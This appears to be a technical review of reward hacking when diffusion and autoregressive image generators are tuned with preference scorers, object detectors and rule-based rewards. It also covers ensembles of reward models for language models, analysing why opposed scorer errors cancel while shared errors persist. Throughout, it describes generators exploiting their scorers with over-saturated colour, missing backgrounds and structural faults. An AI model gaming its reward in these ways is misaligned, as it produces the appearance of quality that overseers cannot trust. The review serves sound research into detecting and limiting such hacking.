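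| Labels from | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random pairs | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

The ensemble never ranks first. PickScore labels slightly outperform it on BrushNet, and HPSv2 labels do on FLUX.1 Fill, by margins about as large as the variation in GPT-4's scoring. But its results are close to the better scorer's on both models, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which scorer suits which model.

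The ensemble's advantage grew when Yuan and colleagues increased either the number of candidates per prompt or the number of training pairs. With HPSv2 labels, the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor all improved with scaling, but GPT-4's rating fell markedly in the later stages. A developer who relied on the three held-out scorers would have missed this decline, even though they included PickScore, which supposedly has the opposite bias. Results with PickScore labels improved with scaling and showed no such fall, but they were weaker than the ensemble's, which were the best on both models and both benchmarks.

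The team chose the learning rate and β separately for each scorer, so the runs differed in more than their labels. On BrushNet, the learning rate for HPSv2 was 100 times that for PickScore and ten times that for the ensemble. A higher rate moves the model further, so it may account for some of HPSv2's decline. On FLUX.1 Fill, the ensemble had ten times the learning rate of HPSv2 and a smaller β, yet it still performed well. The FLUX.1 Fill result is therefore stronger evidence than the BrushNet result that the labels mattered.

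With its chosen settings, the ensemble raised BrushNet's BrushBench total from 79.4 to 83.1 and FLUX.1 Fill's from 83.9 to 87.6. Almost all of BrushNet's gain was in looks (30.3 to 33.5), while structure barely changed (24.0 to 24.1). The EditBench totals also rose, from 57.0 to 61.2 for BrushNet and from 67.0 to 72.3 for FLUX.1 Fill, but they deserve less weight because Yuan and colleagues give BrushNet a total of 72.4 elsewhere in the paper, with the same learning rate and β, and don't explain the 11-point difference.

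People also preferred the tuned models. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of this work, reports a blind study with 30 volunteers and 100 image pairs per comparison. The ensemble-tuned FLUX.1 Fill beat the original in 45% of pairs and tied in 40%, and the tuned BrushNet beat its original in 40% and tied in 43%. The volunteers did not compare ensemble labels with HPSv2 or PickScore labels, so the claim that the ensemble resists hacking better than a single scorer rests on GPT-4's judgments and sample images. GPT-4 agreed with human choices on 86% of 500 test pairs and HPSv2 on 82%, so GPT-4, which was used to expose HPSv2's failure, is only a little more accurate than HPSv2 on ordinary images.

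### Why opposed errors cancel and shared ones do not

Suppose a model produces a plain image that deserves 7 points and a garish one that deserves 6. Scorers A and C both add 2 points for strong colour, and scorer B takes 2 points off.

| | Plain image | Garish image | Preferred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 7 | 6 | Plain |
| Scorer A | 7 | 8 | Garish |
| Scorer B | 7 | 4 | Plain |
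| Scorer C | 7 | 8 | Garish |
| Average of A and B | 7 | 6 | Plain |
| Average of A and C | 7 | 8 | Garish |

Averaging A and B recovers the deserved scores exactly. Averaging A and C leaves the scores unchanged, as would adding ten more scorers like them. If B were neutral and gave the garish image 6, the average would be 7 and the two images would tie, because a neutral scorer would reduce A's bias without cancelling it.

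Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general rule for J scorers whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ:

variance of the averaged error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

When two scorers are averaged, the variance of the combined error is σ²(1 + ρ)/2, where σ² is the error variance of each scorer and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Perfectly opposed errors (ρ = −1) cancel completely, unrelated errors (ρ = 0) leave half the variance, and identical errors (ρ = 1) leave all of it. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scorers' outputs alone, however closely the scorers agree, so detecting it requires an outside measure of quality.

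Inpainting with BrushNet is a favourable case for an ensemble because the two most influential biases push the same visible features (brightness, composition and colour) in opposite directions. The actual ensemble averages ranks rather than scores, so the biases cancel less exactly than in the table. HPSv2 and PickScore place a garish candidate at roughly opposite ends of their rankings, so its average rank depends mostly on the other seven scorers. The ensemble still cannot filter out a defect that all nine scorers miss.

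Yuan and colleagues also tried a calibrated version of the ensemble. Ordinary DPO always rewards widening the gap between the preferred and rejected images, whereas the calibrated version sets a finite target for each pair, based on the difference between the two images' average win rates. With calibration, GPT-4's totals rose from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet and from 87.6 to 88.5 for FLUX.1 Fill, while the HPSv2 scores fell slightly. The team concluded that models trained with the plain ensemble had still been exploiting the scorers to some extent. They also found that calibration amplified biases the scorers share, so they gave the CLIP score and Perception Encoder more weight to offset this.

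Those gains may be partly noise. In another variant, the team weighted each scorer by the total GPT-4 score obtained with its labels. For FLUX.1 Fill on BrushBench, these totals differ by only about 1%, so apart from breaking ties, the weights can have changed few pairs. Yet GPT-4's rating rose by 1.6 points.

### Fixed labels and live scores

Fixed labels restrict what a model can exploit. The scorers judge only candidates from the untuned model, so the tuned model gets no feedback on the new images it produces. A label also records only which image won, so an image that a scorer greatly overrates counts no more than one that wins narrowly.

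Afrin and Shihab show that, for bell-shaped errors, picking the best of K candidates overstates the winner's quality, on average, by at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations of the averaged error. This limit is 2.4 standard deviations for 16 candidates and 3.7 for 1,000. It still holds if the search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain equally well behaved at every step. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, because it can move the generator towards images unlike those the scorers were trained on.

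However, the HPSv2 runs show that fixed labels don't prevent reward hacking. If the preferred image is usually the more colourful one, a model trained with DPO can learn to increase colour in general and produce images more colourful than any of the original candidates.

Live training usually raises scores more than training on a fixed dataset. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compared the two forms of DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across five metrics, DPO on pairs generated during training won 60.0% to 82.5% of comparisons against the untuned model. DPO on a fixed dataset won 57.1% to 73.3%, with a lower win rate on every metric. The higher scores show that live training is better at finding whatever the scorers reward, though they are not themselves evidence of hacking.

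Results from language models suggest that an ensemble may not withstand that power. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems, using the combined judgments of several evaluators as the reward. The ensemble made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as it had with a single evaluator. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) likewise found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models in an ensemble made similar errors.

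Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that mixing scorers with opposing biases produces a compromise between the biases rather than removing them. They also describe the biases differently. In their account, HPSv2 leans towards reddish tones, PickScore towards purple and ImageReward towards overexposure, and the scorers share a bias towards smooth images with little detail. If they are right, averaging HPSv2 and PickScore would blend the red and purple tints instead of neutralising them, and the bias towards smooth images would remain.

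Shen, Yuan and colleagues made claims only about DPO and left reinforcement learning to future work. Their scaling runs give reason to doubt that the biases would also cancel there. With HPSv2 labels, the PickScore rating rose with scaling while the GPT-4 rating fell, so adding PickScore to an HPSv2 reward during reinforcement learning might not penalise whatever lowered the GPT-4 rating.

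## A preference score combined with an object detector: the Janus-Pro experiments

In inpainting, HPSv2 and PickScore partly offset each other because they react to the same colours in opposite ways. Developers more often pair a preference scorer with one that checks content, such as CLIP in DanceGRPO. An object detector is a stricter check because it looks for each requested object separately. Hong and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, trained a generator on a preference score, on a detector and on both together, and examined which faults remained.

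The experiments used Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (1B and 7B). Janus-Pro builds a picture as a sequence of tokens, each standing for a small patch, instead of starting from noise. It predicts each token from the prompt and the earlier tokens, much as a language model predicts words. GRPO works as before, except that training changes the probabilities of token sequences instead of those of denoising steps.

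### What each reward did to the images

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPS, Grounding DINO, an output reward model (ORM), and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. ORM is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to answer "yes" if an image matches its whole prompt and "no" if it doesn't. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

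Each reward produced a recognisable style. Training on HPS led to vivid colours, dramatic lighting and busy backgrounds, and eventually to over-saturated pictures with misplaced objects. Training on the detector or ORM led to plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Hong and colleagues describe these images as flatter, less varied and less realistic.

When the team trained the 1B model on the detector or on ORM, the training score rose steadily, while HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA (a measure of image quality) clearly fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. The team plots only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any training reward.

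With HPS and the detector together, the gains were smaller and steadier, but the pictures still looked over-saturated. Hong and colleagues explain this by noting that training remained biased towards HPS gains. A likely mechanism appears in the detector reward that Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, defined for the same set of training prompts:

| Prompt specifies | Detector reward |
|---|---|
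| A spatial relation | 0.6 × position score + 0.4 × share of objects found |
| Numbers of objects | Share of objects present in exactly the right number |
| Neither | Share of objects found |

Once the model draws the right objects in the right places, the detector gives every image in a group 1.0 and no longer separates them. Suppose the developer averages the two scores, as Jiang and colleagues do, and four images have HPS scores of 0.27, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.32. If the detector gives all four images 1.0, their advantages are the same as under HPS alone. If it gives the first image 0.5 for a missing object, that image's advantage is about −1.7 and the others' lie between 0.5 and 0.7, so HPS has little effect. The detector therefore protects against missing objects, while differences in everything else, including colour, are rewarded only through HPS.

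### Results on WISE

WISE is a benchmark of 1,000 prompts that require some knowledge of the world. For example, if a prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, rates each image for consistency with the prompt's meaning, realism and aesthetic quality. The overall score is 0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × aesthetic quality.

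| Reward | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B | Overall, 7B | Realism, 1B | Overall, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 | 0.355 | 0.278 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 | 0.452 | 0.359 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.469 | 0.410 | 0.329 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.485 | 0.475 | 0.370 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 | 0.481 | 0.379 |
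| T2I-R1 | 0.466 | 0.593 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.495 | 0.392 |

With the 7B model, HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. Adding the detector more than reversed both losses. The combination also beat HPS alone and the detector alone on all three ratings, whereas a compromise would have landed between them. Each scorer apparently limited damage that the other caused. On realism, however, ORM alone did slightly better than the combination (0.580 against 0.570), so a developer could also have avoided the loss of realism by using ORM alone.

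On the 1B model, however, HPS raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452. The untuned 1B model generates such poor images that almost any of these rewards improves it. Stable Diffusion 1.4, also a weak generator, improved similarly with HPS alone.

### Whether more scorers helped

T2I-R1, in the last row, is a training method that combines more scorers. Hong and colleagues describe its reward as HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a visual question-answering (VQA) model, which answers short questions about an image. At 7B its overall score is 0.5157, against 0.5161 for HPS combined with the detector. This comparison can't establish that the two extra scorers add nothing.

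The total in the T2I-R1 row doesn't match its three ratings, which give 0.5117 under the benchmark's formula, so either the total or one of the ratings is probably a misprint. The totals in all the other rows match their ratings.

Besides changing the reward, T2I-R1 has the model write a short description of the image before drawing it, and training improves both. The description matters a great deal on WISE, because the model can use it to work out that the prompt calls for mooncakes. When Jiang and colleagues trained the 7B model without this step, it scored 0.35 on cultural prompts, compared with 0.56 for the full method. They trained for 1,600 steps, roughly half the length of Hong and colleagues' runs, with a KL weight of 0.01.

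It is also unclear which scorers "T2I-R1" refers to, because Jiang and colleagues' final model used only HPS, Grounding DINO and the VQA model, while the code published with *T2I-R1* (2025) lets users choose any combination of the four scorers. Scores from the two papers are not directly comparable, since Jiang and colleagues report 0.35 overall on WISE for the untuned 7B model and Hong and colleagues report 0.469.

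Jiang and colleagues' own comparison of rewards is a fairer test. It uses T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts that specify objects' attributes and relations, such as a black squirrel beside a brown nut.

| Reward | Colour | Texture | Spatial relations | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.494 | 0.206 | 0.356 |
| HPS | 0.813 | 0.731 | 0.238 | 0.390 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.742 | 0.649 | 0.304 | 0.387 |
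| VQA model | 0.817 | 0.731 | 0.297 | 0.405 |
| ORM | 0.782 | 0.701 | 0.330 | 0.396 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.821 | 0.744 | 0.319 | 0.401 |
| These two and the VQA model | 0.813 | 0.724 | 0.338 | 0.399 |
| All four | 0.760 | 0.690 | 0.280 | 0.392 |

HPS and the detector complement each other here too. HPS is strong on colour and texture, the detector is strong on position, and combining them beats using either alone on every measure shown. Adding the VQA model slightly improves spatial relations but slightly lowers other scores. Adding ORM as well lowers every score, including spatial relations, where ORM alone had done well.

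Jiang and colleagues don't explain the drop. It may have occurred because they average raw scores, which gives the most influence to the scorer with the widest spread. In Hong and colleagues' published examples, HPS ranges only from about 0.23 to 0.34, whereas ORM is often exactly 0 or 1. Normalising each scorer separately, as DanceGRPO does, would have reduced this imbalance. The drop could also be chance variation in a single run.

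Jiang and colleagues argue that using several scorers also keeps the model from hacking any one of them. Their evidence is a small human study in which eight graduate students ranked four models' images purely on visual appeal. An image earned 3 points for first place and none for last. The model trained on HPS, the detector and the VQA model averaged 2.06, and the model trained on HPS and the detector averaged 1.94. The model trained on the VQA model alone averaged 0.22, so the students put it last nearly every time, although it has the best T2I-CompBench score for complex prompts in the table above. The fourth model, also trained on a single scorer, averaged 1.78. The study shows that the VQA model is a very bad reward by itself, but it is only weak evidence that mixtures generally produce better-looking images than single scorers.

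### The faults that every reward left in place

Hong and colleagues found three kinds of structural fault in the images from models trained on each of their four rewards. Some objects had impossible shapes, such as a warped tennis racket. Some appeared twice or in pieces, with extra limbs or overlapping outlines. Others merged. For example, a prompt for a person next to a bear produced a human body with a bear's head.

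The detector rule does little about such faults, because none of its terms depends on an object's shape. It also scores two cups the same as one unless the prompt gives a number.

The team tested the scorers directly on the 202 pairs of clean and faulty images mentioned earlier. In the table, accuracy counts a tie as half a success, so guessing would give about 50%.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
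|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

ImageReward was the best existing scorer at 68%, and ArtifactReward is the team's own. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA, another measure of image quality, scored the faulty image higher more often than chance would explain, so training on either could encourage such faults. The detector gave the two images different scores in 59 pairs and was right in 46 of them, but it tied in the other 143. When the detector is combined with HPS, the ranking in those tied pairs depends on HPS, whose accuracy is close to chance.

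One of the team's examples shows how a whole mixture can fail. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the scores were:

| Scorer | Clean image | Faulty image |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.227 | 0.290 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ORM | 0.603 | 1.0 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.788 | 0.438 |

The faulty image scores at least as high as the other image with each of the first three scorers, so it has a higher total under any weighted sum of them that includes HPS or ORM.

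Hong and colleagues go further and call the faults a form of reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without producing correct structure. The evidence that training creates the faults is weaker than the evidence that it fails to remove them. On EvalAlign, a benchmark in which a multimodal language model rates how realistic an image looks, the untuned 1B model scored 0.764, and the five trained versions they report scored between 0.756 and 0.784. At 7B, the untuned model scored 0.869 and the trained ones between 0.854 and 0.906. Most of the faults were probably there before tuning, and none of the rewards did much to penalize them.

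### How ArtifactReward works

If no scorer in the mixture penalises a fault, the obvious step is to add one that does. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing multimodal language model, without changing its weights. They changed only the question they put to it, using a method called automatic prompt optimisation:

1. They labelled about 200 generated images as clean or faulty.
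2. They began with a simple question: "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?"
3. They recorded the probability of "yes" for each image and collected the errors, meaning clean images above 0.5 and faulty ones below it.
4. A language model looked at samples of these errors, wrote an account of what was wrong with the question and proposed new versions.
5. They scored every version on the labelled images, kept the best few and repeated the last two steps. The final question is the version with the highest score.

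The score in the last step is the log-likelihood of the labels. With p as the normalised probability of "yes", and y equal to 1 for a faulty image and 0 for a clean one, each image contributes

y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

A confident wrong answer gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. If p is 0.9 for a clean image, the contribution is log(0.1), or about −2.3. If p is 0.6, it is about −0.9.

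In the team's example of a finished question, the model must look for strange lighting, misplaced objects, blending errors and other oddities that make an image less realistic, and must ignore deliberate artistic style. During training, the reward is the normalised probability of "no":

R = 1 / (1 + exp(log p_yes − log p_no)) = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the reward is 0.75. Unlike the detector's score, this reward varies continuously, so it can distinguish between two images that both contain all the right objects.

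*MagicMirror* (2025) built the same kind of judge by labelling about 340,000 generated images for faults in anatomy, attributes and interactions between objects, then using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the task. Prompt optimisation needs far fewer labels, but it can only bring out what the model can already detect, so a better prompt may not help if Qwen can't detect a sixth finger.

### What ArtifactReward improved and what it cost

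Adding ArtifactReward raised the WISE realism rating in every setting. The next table gives the 7B results without and with it.

| Other rewards | Realism | Aesthetic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 | 0.516 → 0.523 |
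| T2I-R1 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 | 0.516 → 0.535 |

The aesthetic rating fell by 0.07 to 0.09 in the three settings that include HPS and barely changed in the other two. Similarly, the 1B model's rating fell by 0.05 to 0.08 in the settings with HPS and did not fall in the others. ArtifactReward therefore probably removes the strong colour and lighting that HPS encourages, as Hong and colleagues also suggest. Whether this makes the images worse depends on the viewer. GPT-4o's aesthetic rating went up when training on HPS produced over-saturated images, so a lower rating may partly reflect an improvement.

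Some gains were close to zero. For HPS with the detector at 7B, the overall WISE score rose by only 0.006. Realism added 0.015 to the weighted total, the lower aesthetic rating subtracted 0.009, and consistency barely changed. On LMM4LMM, a benchmark that uses two fine-tuned multimodal models as judges, the score for the same setting fell from 1.0156 to 1.0152. Its perception score, which covers clarity, authenticity and looks, fell from 0.4615 to 0.4558. EvalAlign ratings rose much more, for example from 0.854 to 1.068 when the team added ArtifactReward to HPS at 7B. However, the 7B EvalAlign figures for Grounding DINO and for HPS with Grounding DINO match to four decimal places, both with and without ArtifactReward, so one pair is probably a copying error.

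The 80% accuracy on the image pairs calls for similar caution. Hong and colleagues don't state that the 202 test pairs were separate from the roughly 200 images they used to choose the question. If the two sets overlap, the figure partly measures how well the question fits the images used to choose it. Choosing a paragraph of text leaves less room for overfitting than adjusting billions of weights, but picking the best of many candidates can still overfit. The improved ratings from GPT-4o and EvalAlign are better evidence that ArtifactReward detects something real, since neither used the labelled images.

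Those judges can't show whether a model could learn to exploit ArtifactReward too. It scored the faulty image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so a generator could find errors to exploit. Its question also concerns only the image, so a nearly empty picture could score very well. The other scorers would discourage this because the requested objects would be missing, but they might not discourage the model from avoiding hands, crowds and other things that are hard to draw. Hong and colleagues don't report a run with ArtifactReward as the only reward, which would have exposed its weaknesses fastest. They also don't compare the tuned models by human rating, so the results would not reveal a fault that both Qwen and the automated judges overlook.

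### Why shared errors limit a mixture

The faults survive for a reason that applies to any average of scorers. Suppose there are K scorers, each one's error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation r, where r is between 0 and 1. An error here is the difference between an image's score and the score it deserves. Each scorer's error can then be split into two parts,

e_k = c + u_k

where c is the same for every scorer and u_k belongs to scorer k alone. The shared part has variance r · s², the private part has variance (1 − r) · s², and the parts are uncorrelated with one another. Averaging the K scorers leaves c untouched, while the private parts partly cancel and their variance shrinks by a factor of K. The variance of the averaged error is therefore

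s² · (r + (1 − r)/K)

This is Afrin and Shihab's rule from the inpainting section, rearranged to show that the variance never falls below r · s², however many scorers the developer adds.

| Number of scorers | r = 0 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s² | 1.00 s² |
| 2 | 0.50 s² | 0.80 s² |
| 4 | 0.25 s² | 0.70 s² |
| 10 | 0.10 s² | 0.64 s² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.60 s² |

Four uncorrelated scorers remove three quarters of the error variance. If their correlation is 0.6, they remove less than a third, and the standard deviation of the error falls by only 16%. Going from four to ten scorers with this correlation gains very little. A combination can do better than the r = 0 column only if the scorers' biases point in opposite directions, as those of HPSv2 and PickScore do in inpainting.

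A low correlation doesn't rule out a shared failure. Scorers can make largely unrelated errors on most images and still all fail to penalize a warped racket.

The formula is also optimistic, because it describes the average error over images that were not selected for their scores. Training does select for high scores, and mixing scorers changes which errors raise the score most. With four scorers, an image that raises one scorer's private error by one point raises the average by a quarter of a point, while one that raises the shared error by the same amount raises the average by a full point. Mixing therefore removes much of the incentive to exploit any one scorer, but training still favors images that exploit the remaining errors, and a growing share of those are errors that all the scorers make.

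### The same limit in language models

Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect of related errors in reward models for text. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same human judgments, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles of five separately pretrained models with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

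All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 outputs, they chose differently more than half the time. This is the sort of disagreement an ensemble can use. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the team let each reward choose among many candidate summaries and counted how often a larger reward model scored the choice above the original model's output:

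| Reward used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Ensembles performed better when their members were more independent of each other, as the formula predicts. Reinforcement learning moves outputs much further from the original model than choosing among candidates does. During this training, the larger model's rating sometimes fell even as the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with the separately pretrained ensembles.

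But the ensembles all failed to prevent some kinds of reward hacking, because every member rewarded them. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. When the team trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements.

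Eisenstein and colleagues also tried more cautious ways of combining scores, such as taking the lowest score or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. Neither was consistently better than the plain mean. These rules penalise outputs on which the members' scores differ, so they can't penalise a recurring flaw that all the members reward. The team's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but often not for outputs far from their training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

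Later work on language models is consistent with this. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that use less compute because their members share one backbone and differ only in a small final layer. It cites a comparison in which ensembles resisted reward hacking better when each member had its own low-rank changes to the backbone. It also cites work stressing the need for varied reward signals.

The image scorers in the Janus-Pro experiments differ from one another far more, in both design and training data, than Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models do. They still all failed to detect the same fault, because none of them had learned to check an object's structure. For this fault, what the added scorer measured mattered more than how much its design differed from the others. At 7B, adding the detector to HPS raised consistency by 0.062 and realism by 0.095. Adding ArtifactReward instead raised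 realism by 0.186, about twice as much, but consistency by only 0.010.

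## Rule-based scores combined with preference scores: object counts and rendered text

Training on a rule-based reward can make an image generator worse even when the reward scores every image correctly, because it measures only a small part of what people want from an image.

Developers who tune diffusion and flow models on rules mostly use GenEval or a text reward. GenEval appeared in earlier sections as a benchmark, but its object checks can equally serve as a reward. For the text reward, a program reads the words in the image (optical character recognition, or OCR) and computes

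r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

where N_ref is the number of characters requested and N_e is the number of single-character edits needed to correct what the program read. If the prompt asks for a sign saying "BAKERY" and the image shows "BAKFRY", the reward is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The correct word earns 1.0 whether it hangs above a detailed shopfront or floats on a blank wall.

### How a model exploits a correct check

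Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained a generator on GenEval alone and found that it often drew the right objects in a simplified composition with no background. This could begin very early in training. They also observed hacking of preference scores, mostly as recurring styles and colours, but say that hacking of rule-based rewards is typically more severe.

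They don't explain why plain scenes win, but selection alone would be enough. Suppose a prompt asks for four dogs. The untuned model draws a busy scene 80% of the time and a plain one 20% of the time, and it gets the number right in 30% of the busy scenes and 60% of the plain ones. Plain scenes then make up a third of the correct images. If each round of training made the model reproduce its correct images, the share of plain scenes would rise from 20% to 33% after one round, 50% after two and 67% after three. The detector makes no mistakes in this example, but it gives no credit for a background, so leaving one out doesn't lower the score.

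In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow model, using Flow-GRPO (Jie Liu and colleagues, May 2025) without the KL penalty. After 2,000 steps of training on GenEval, the GenEval score had risen from 0.63 to 0.95, but HPSv3 had fallen from 9.70 to 6.73. Diversity, which measures how much images for the same prompt differ, had fallen from 21.8 to 15.6. Training on the text reward for 600 steps raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.93 but lowered HPSv3 to 8.11. It also lowered GenEval to 0.52, so the model had become worse at drawing the requested objects.

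In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), expert evaluators compared Stable Diffusion 3 with a version tuned on the text reward and judged the tuned version worse on both aesthetics and image quality.

Part of the harm comes from the optimiser. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) examines a hacked model's prediction of the finished image at successive denoising steps. Early predictions contain little besides the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, and late ones keep noise that the original model would have removed. The paper attributes both problems to the cap on update size. The cap should limit both increases and decreases in the probability of a denoising step, but in Flow-GRPO the limit on increases never took effect, so training could move the model too far towards high-scoring images. The proposed fix corrects the cap without changing the reward. Human evaluators compared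 100 pairs of images for each of the two tasks and clearly favoured the corrected version on image quality.

### GenEval and HPS together: Explicit Critic Guidance

Liang and colleagues address the missing backgrounds by adding HPS to the reward. They train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method related to GRPO. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward instead of comparing several images for the same prompt.

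The critic is a copy of the generator with small added layers that turn its internal features into a single number, V(z_t, t, y), which predicts the final reward from the noisy image z_t at time t for the prompt y. A copy of the generator can already interpret noisy images, whereas earlier critics had to judge a reconstruction of the finished picture, which is blurry in the early steps. During a short warm-up, only the critic trains, by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the actual rewards. Then both networks train together. If the critic predicts 0.4 before a denoising step and 0.6 after it, that step gets credit of roughly +0.2, so the model learns which steps helped as well as which images succeeded.

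The critic has a separate output layer for each reward. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gave a GenEval score of 0.499, compared with 0.424 when a single output predicted all the rewards.

The next table compares training on one scorer with training on CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval at equal weights. In each cell, the first figure comes from a model trained on that column's scorer alone and the second from the model trained on all three.

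| Generator and method | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, GRPO | 0.334 → 0.281 | 0.378 → 0.347 | 0.589 → 0.469 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, critic | 0.343 → 0.290 | 0.391 → 0.344 | 0.639 → 0.499 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO | 0.301 → 0.280 | 0.360 → 0.339 | 0.962 → 0.771 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, critic | 0.303 → 0.277 | 0.364 → 0.313 | 0.976 → 0.924 |

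Every score is lower with the mixture. Liang and colleagues attribute this to partial conflict between the rewards, but the training data may also contribute. They draw prompts equally from three datasets and label each prompt with a reward type, which suggests that each image receives only one of the three rewards. If so, each scorer rates a third as many images as it would if used alone. HPS would also never score the images made for GenEval prompts, so it could restore their backgrounds only through what the model learned on other prompts.

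On the newer generator, the critic beats GRPO only on GenEval, while GRPO has higher CLIP and HPS scores. Liang and colleagues rank their own method first by adding the three scores together, but GenEval varies far more than the other two and so determines the ranking. They also train and sample without classifier-free guidance. Without it, the untuned model scores only 0.20 on GenEval, compared with 0.63 in He and colleagues' tests, so much of the rise to 0.92 may be improvement that guidance would have provided.

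Liang and colleagues don't report an HPS score for the model trained on GenEval alone, so these figures don't measure how HPS affected the images. The evidence is a set of sample images from GenEval training with and without HPS. With HPS, the requested objects remain, the scenes are richer and the compositions look more natural. Liang and colleagues found that the second reward delayed hacking and made it milder, but that shortcuts could still take over with enough training, so they recommend stopping early.

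### Larger mixtures and what each model trained on

DiffusionNFT, which Kaiwen Zheng and colleagues published in September 2025, trains faster than Flow-GRPO because it doesn't need to store the denoising steps. It generates finished images, scores them, adds fresh noise to them and trains the model to denoise towards the high-scoring ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, build on this approach. Their starting point is a known result about training with a KL penalty. If training fully succeeds, the probability of each image x becomes

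p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where p_ref is the reference model's probability, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z is a constant for each prompt. Nobody can calculate Z in practice. But it is the same for every image made from one prompt, so it cancels when two images are compared:

r(x_1) − r(x_2) = β · [log(p*(x_1)/p_ref(x_1)) − log(p*(x_2)/p_ref(x_2))]

Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) trains the model until differences in its log-probabilities match differences in reward. With β = 1, if one image scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's should become about 2.7 times what it was under the reference model.

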